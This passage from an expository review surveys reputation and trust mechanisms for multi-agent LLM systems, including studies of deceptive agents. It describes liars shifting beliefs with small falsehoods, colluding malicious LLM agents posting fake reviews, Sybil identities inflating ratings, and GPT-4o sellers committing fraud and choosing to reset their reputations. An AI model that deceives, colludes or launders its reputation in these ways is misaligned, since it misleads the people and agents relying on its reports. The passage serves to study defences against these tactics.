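Most models fell between image scoring and standing, and in most model families the larger and newer versions were closer to standing. Models therefore use context more than the people in Milinski and colleagues' donor game did, at least when the prompt states the recipient's reputation. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. Verdicts also varied with the kind of help requested and with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, so a single model can judge the same act differently.

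Disagreement can spread from one judgement to the next. Suppose A considers M good and B considers M bad, perhaps because one of them misremembers something. If both then see K refuse to help M, they may disagree about K, and if they later see L help K, they may disagree about L too.

| | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| K refuses M | both: bad | A: bad, B: good | A: bad, B: good |
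| L helps K | both: good | both: good | A: bad, B: good |

Under image scoring, A and B never disagree about these acts, because their opinion of the recipient doesn't matter. Under standing, they disagree about K but agree again about L. Under stern judging, their disagreement about M leads them to disagree about K and then about L, although both saw the same events and applied the same rule.

Pires and colleagues used a mathematical model to study the long-term consequences. In the model, a hundred individuals play a donor game, all judge others by the rule extracted from one language model, and tend to copy strategies that earn more. No language model plays in this population, so the results show what would happen if everyone adopted a rule, not what a society of language-model agents would do.

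When everyone shares one opinion of each individual, stern judging produces the most cooperation, at about 96%. Standing reaches about 75%, image scoring 51% and shunning 24%. These figures assume that the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up and that errors occur 1% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B's rule therefore does best among the models' rules.

When each individual keeps its own opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule falls almost to zero. If opinions drift so far apart that any two observers agree only by chance, and each considers half the population good, then refusing to help looks good to the half of observers who consider the recipient bad, and helping looks good to the rest. Helping then earns no better reputation than refusing, and it still lowers the helper's payoff, so defectors take over. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring,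 produces only moderate cooperation, but that cooperation falls much less when opinions are private.

The best judge therefore depends on how widely agents share their opinions. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, all the models they tested moved towards image scoring. That would help a society with private opinions, but it could lower cooperation in one with shared opinions if the models would otherwise follow standing.

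Gossip can turn private opinions into shared ones. In the mathematical model, one randomly chosen individual at a time adopts another's opinions. Of the original disagreement, 37% remains when the number of exchanges equals the number of individuals, and 5% remains when it is three times that number. RepuNet's gossip could have a similar effect among its agents, but the model assumes that individuals share their opinions honestly.

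### How liars gain standing

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) drops that assumption. Its agents are programs that follow fixed rules, not language models. They talk in pairs, only about how honest some agent is, and every agent wants others to consider it honest. Each statement may be true or false, and how often an agent lies is part of its character.

Most agents "blush" in 10% of their lies, which can reveal the lie to the listener. Otherwise, the listener judges a statement mainly by the speaker's reputation and by how closely it matches what the listener already believes. Liars exploit this by tracking what each listener probably believes and shifting those beliefs only slightly.

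Suppose a listener believes that M tells the truth 80% of the time, and a liar wants to damage M's reputation. Claiming that M is honest only 10% of the time would probably expose the liar, but a claim of 70% sounds like an ordinary difference of opinion. If the listener accepts it, M's reputation falls a little. The listener also counts the lie as an honest statement, which improves the liar's reputation and makes the next lie more likely to succeed.

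Each agent keeps a list of friends, who speak better of it than others do, and a list of enemies, who speak worse of it. When it lies, it praises its friends and criticizes its enemies. Two liars can therefore end up praising each other without agreeing to. Some agents also seek listeners with the best reputations, because others will believe what those listeners repeat.

All of this works because listeners' only evidence about M is what others tell them. A word-deed record compiled by a program would give them other evidence, but one compiled from witnesses' reports would have the same weakness.

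### Testing what witnesses report

One defence is for each agent to give its own observations more weight than other agents' reports and to reject reports that differ too much from those observations. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this into RAPS, a system in which several agents answer questions together and no central program decides which agents to trust.

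When an agent passes work to a peer, it makes a separate call to the language model to check the reply. It counts each peer's faulty and sound replies, starting both counts at 1. Before adding a new result, it multiplies both counts by 0.9 so that recent behaviour matters more. Once faulty replies make up 70% of the total, it stops sending work to that peer. Two faulty replies at the start are enough, because they raise the share from 50% to 68% and then to 77%. After that, the peer has no direct way to improve its record with this agent.

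Agents can also ask witnesses for their counts. The system takes the difference between the share of faulty replies in the witness's counts and the agent's own estimate, divides it by their combined uncertainty, and rejects the report if the result exceeds a cut-off. Accepted reports count for less than first-hand evidence. The table shows how this would work for agent A and peer J with an illustrative cut-off of 2.

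| A's counts for J (faulty, sound) | Witness's counts (faulty, sound) | Test result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 3.5 | rejected |
| 2, 8 | 3, 7 | 0.5 | accepted |
| 1, 1 | 8, 2 | 1.0 | accepted |

The test catches crude lies told to an agent with experience of J, but it misses small lies, the kind told in the simulation by Enßlin and colleagues. It also gives little protection to an agent with no experience of J, because that agent's own estimate is too uncertain to show that a report is false.

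It can also reject a true warning. If J has treated A well but cheated the witness, A cannot tell the witness's honest report from the crude lie in the first row, so it ignores the report and trusts the witness less in future. This is especially dangerous when J is a patient opportunist, because J may have betrayed only the witness.

The agent also accepts reports from witnesses it already trusts, whatever the test result. But the formula as printed raises a witness's score each time the test rejects one of its reports, which is the wrong way round. This may be only a slip in the paper.

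Li and colleagues instructed some agents to give misleading answers and measured how well the whole system resisted them on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Truthful agents | Liars | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

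With three liars among five agents, reputation raised accuracy by almost 50 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. The group then did about as well as a single agent, which answered 81.7% of the questions correctly. Liars can outnumber truthful agents without controlling the group's answers because each agent checks replies for itself instead of counting votes.

However, the model already knew most of the answers, so it could spot misleading ones fairly easily, whereas an agent in a war game can't check a promise of peace until the next turn. The liars also lied about the questions, not about one another. Li and colleagues didn't test false ratings or measure the effect of the witness test separately, so their results support first-hand checks much more than they support the defence against false reports.

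### False ratings and new names

A test that compares reports assumes that they come from different agents. In a *Sybil attack*, one agent pretends to be many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses identities A, B and C to report good experiences with identity D, which is also its own. To an inexperienced agent, the three consistent reports look like strong evidence.

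Fake ratings already seem to be a problem in practice. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a decentralised system in which AI agents have public ratings. Some patterns in the ratings looked more like automated promotion than independent reviews. When the researchers removed ratings they had flagged as coming from fake identities, many agents had no valid ratings left. Flagging a rating does not prove it is fake, but an agent consulting such a system would often be unable to tell a genuine reputation from an invented one.

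*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) simulates collusion in an online market, where groups of malicious language-model agents can coordinate fake reviews, inflated sales figures and waves of negative reviews against others. These tactics target ratings of sellers and goods, not records of whether agents kept their declarations. None of the studies discussed here let agents falsify such records, so it is untested how much of the benefit in Bhandary and colleagues' game would remain if agents wrote the entries themselves.

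Making fake identities expensive makes them less useful. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate ratings from payments instead of reviews. A provider's rating for a particular buyer depends on chains of payments that link it to providers the buyer already trusts. Fake accounts that pay only one another have no such link, so they add nothing to the rating. The researchers, who work at the payments company Circle, used 66 million payments made by AI agents over 157 days and simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating these ratings cost an attacker 20% of what the buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating ratings from a standard method based on similarity. A language model might find a cheaper attack than the simulated ones.

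An agent with a bad record can also return under a new name. If others believe newcomers at once, the agent loses nothing by having lied. If they make newcomers wait to be believed, honest newcomers have to wait too. In the earlier example, where being believed is worth 1 a turn and the game continues with probability 0.8, a lie that gains 3 stops being worthwhile only if every newcomer goes unbelieved for at least seven turns.

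In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds, and sellers could advertise cheap goods as high quality. During the game, the researchers asked sellers what they would do if past fraud had left them with many bad reviews and they could start again with a clean record. Sellers chose to start again in 63.4% of answers, averaged over five runs.

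This measures how sellers answered a hypothetical question, not how often they changed identity. The question also described the damage to their reputation in strong terms and presented a reset as the way to clear it. In the market, buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so sellers lost no sales from a bad rating and had little reason to escape one.

Deposits reduced deception more than ratings alone did. In a second version of the market, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit from a false claim into a $2 loss. Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, although the deposits made little difference when Lei and colleagues told sellers they were in a price war.

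A seller can't recover a lost deposit by taking a new name, so this kind of penalty works even if reputations are easy to discard. But someone has to establish whether the seller's claim was false. In this market, buyers always discovered the true quality and every justified challenge succeeded. If the judge makes mistakes, honest sellers lose deposits, just as mistakes give honest agents bad records.
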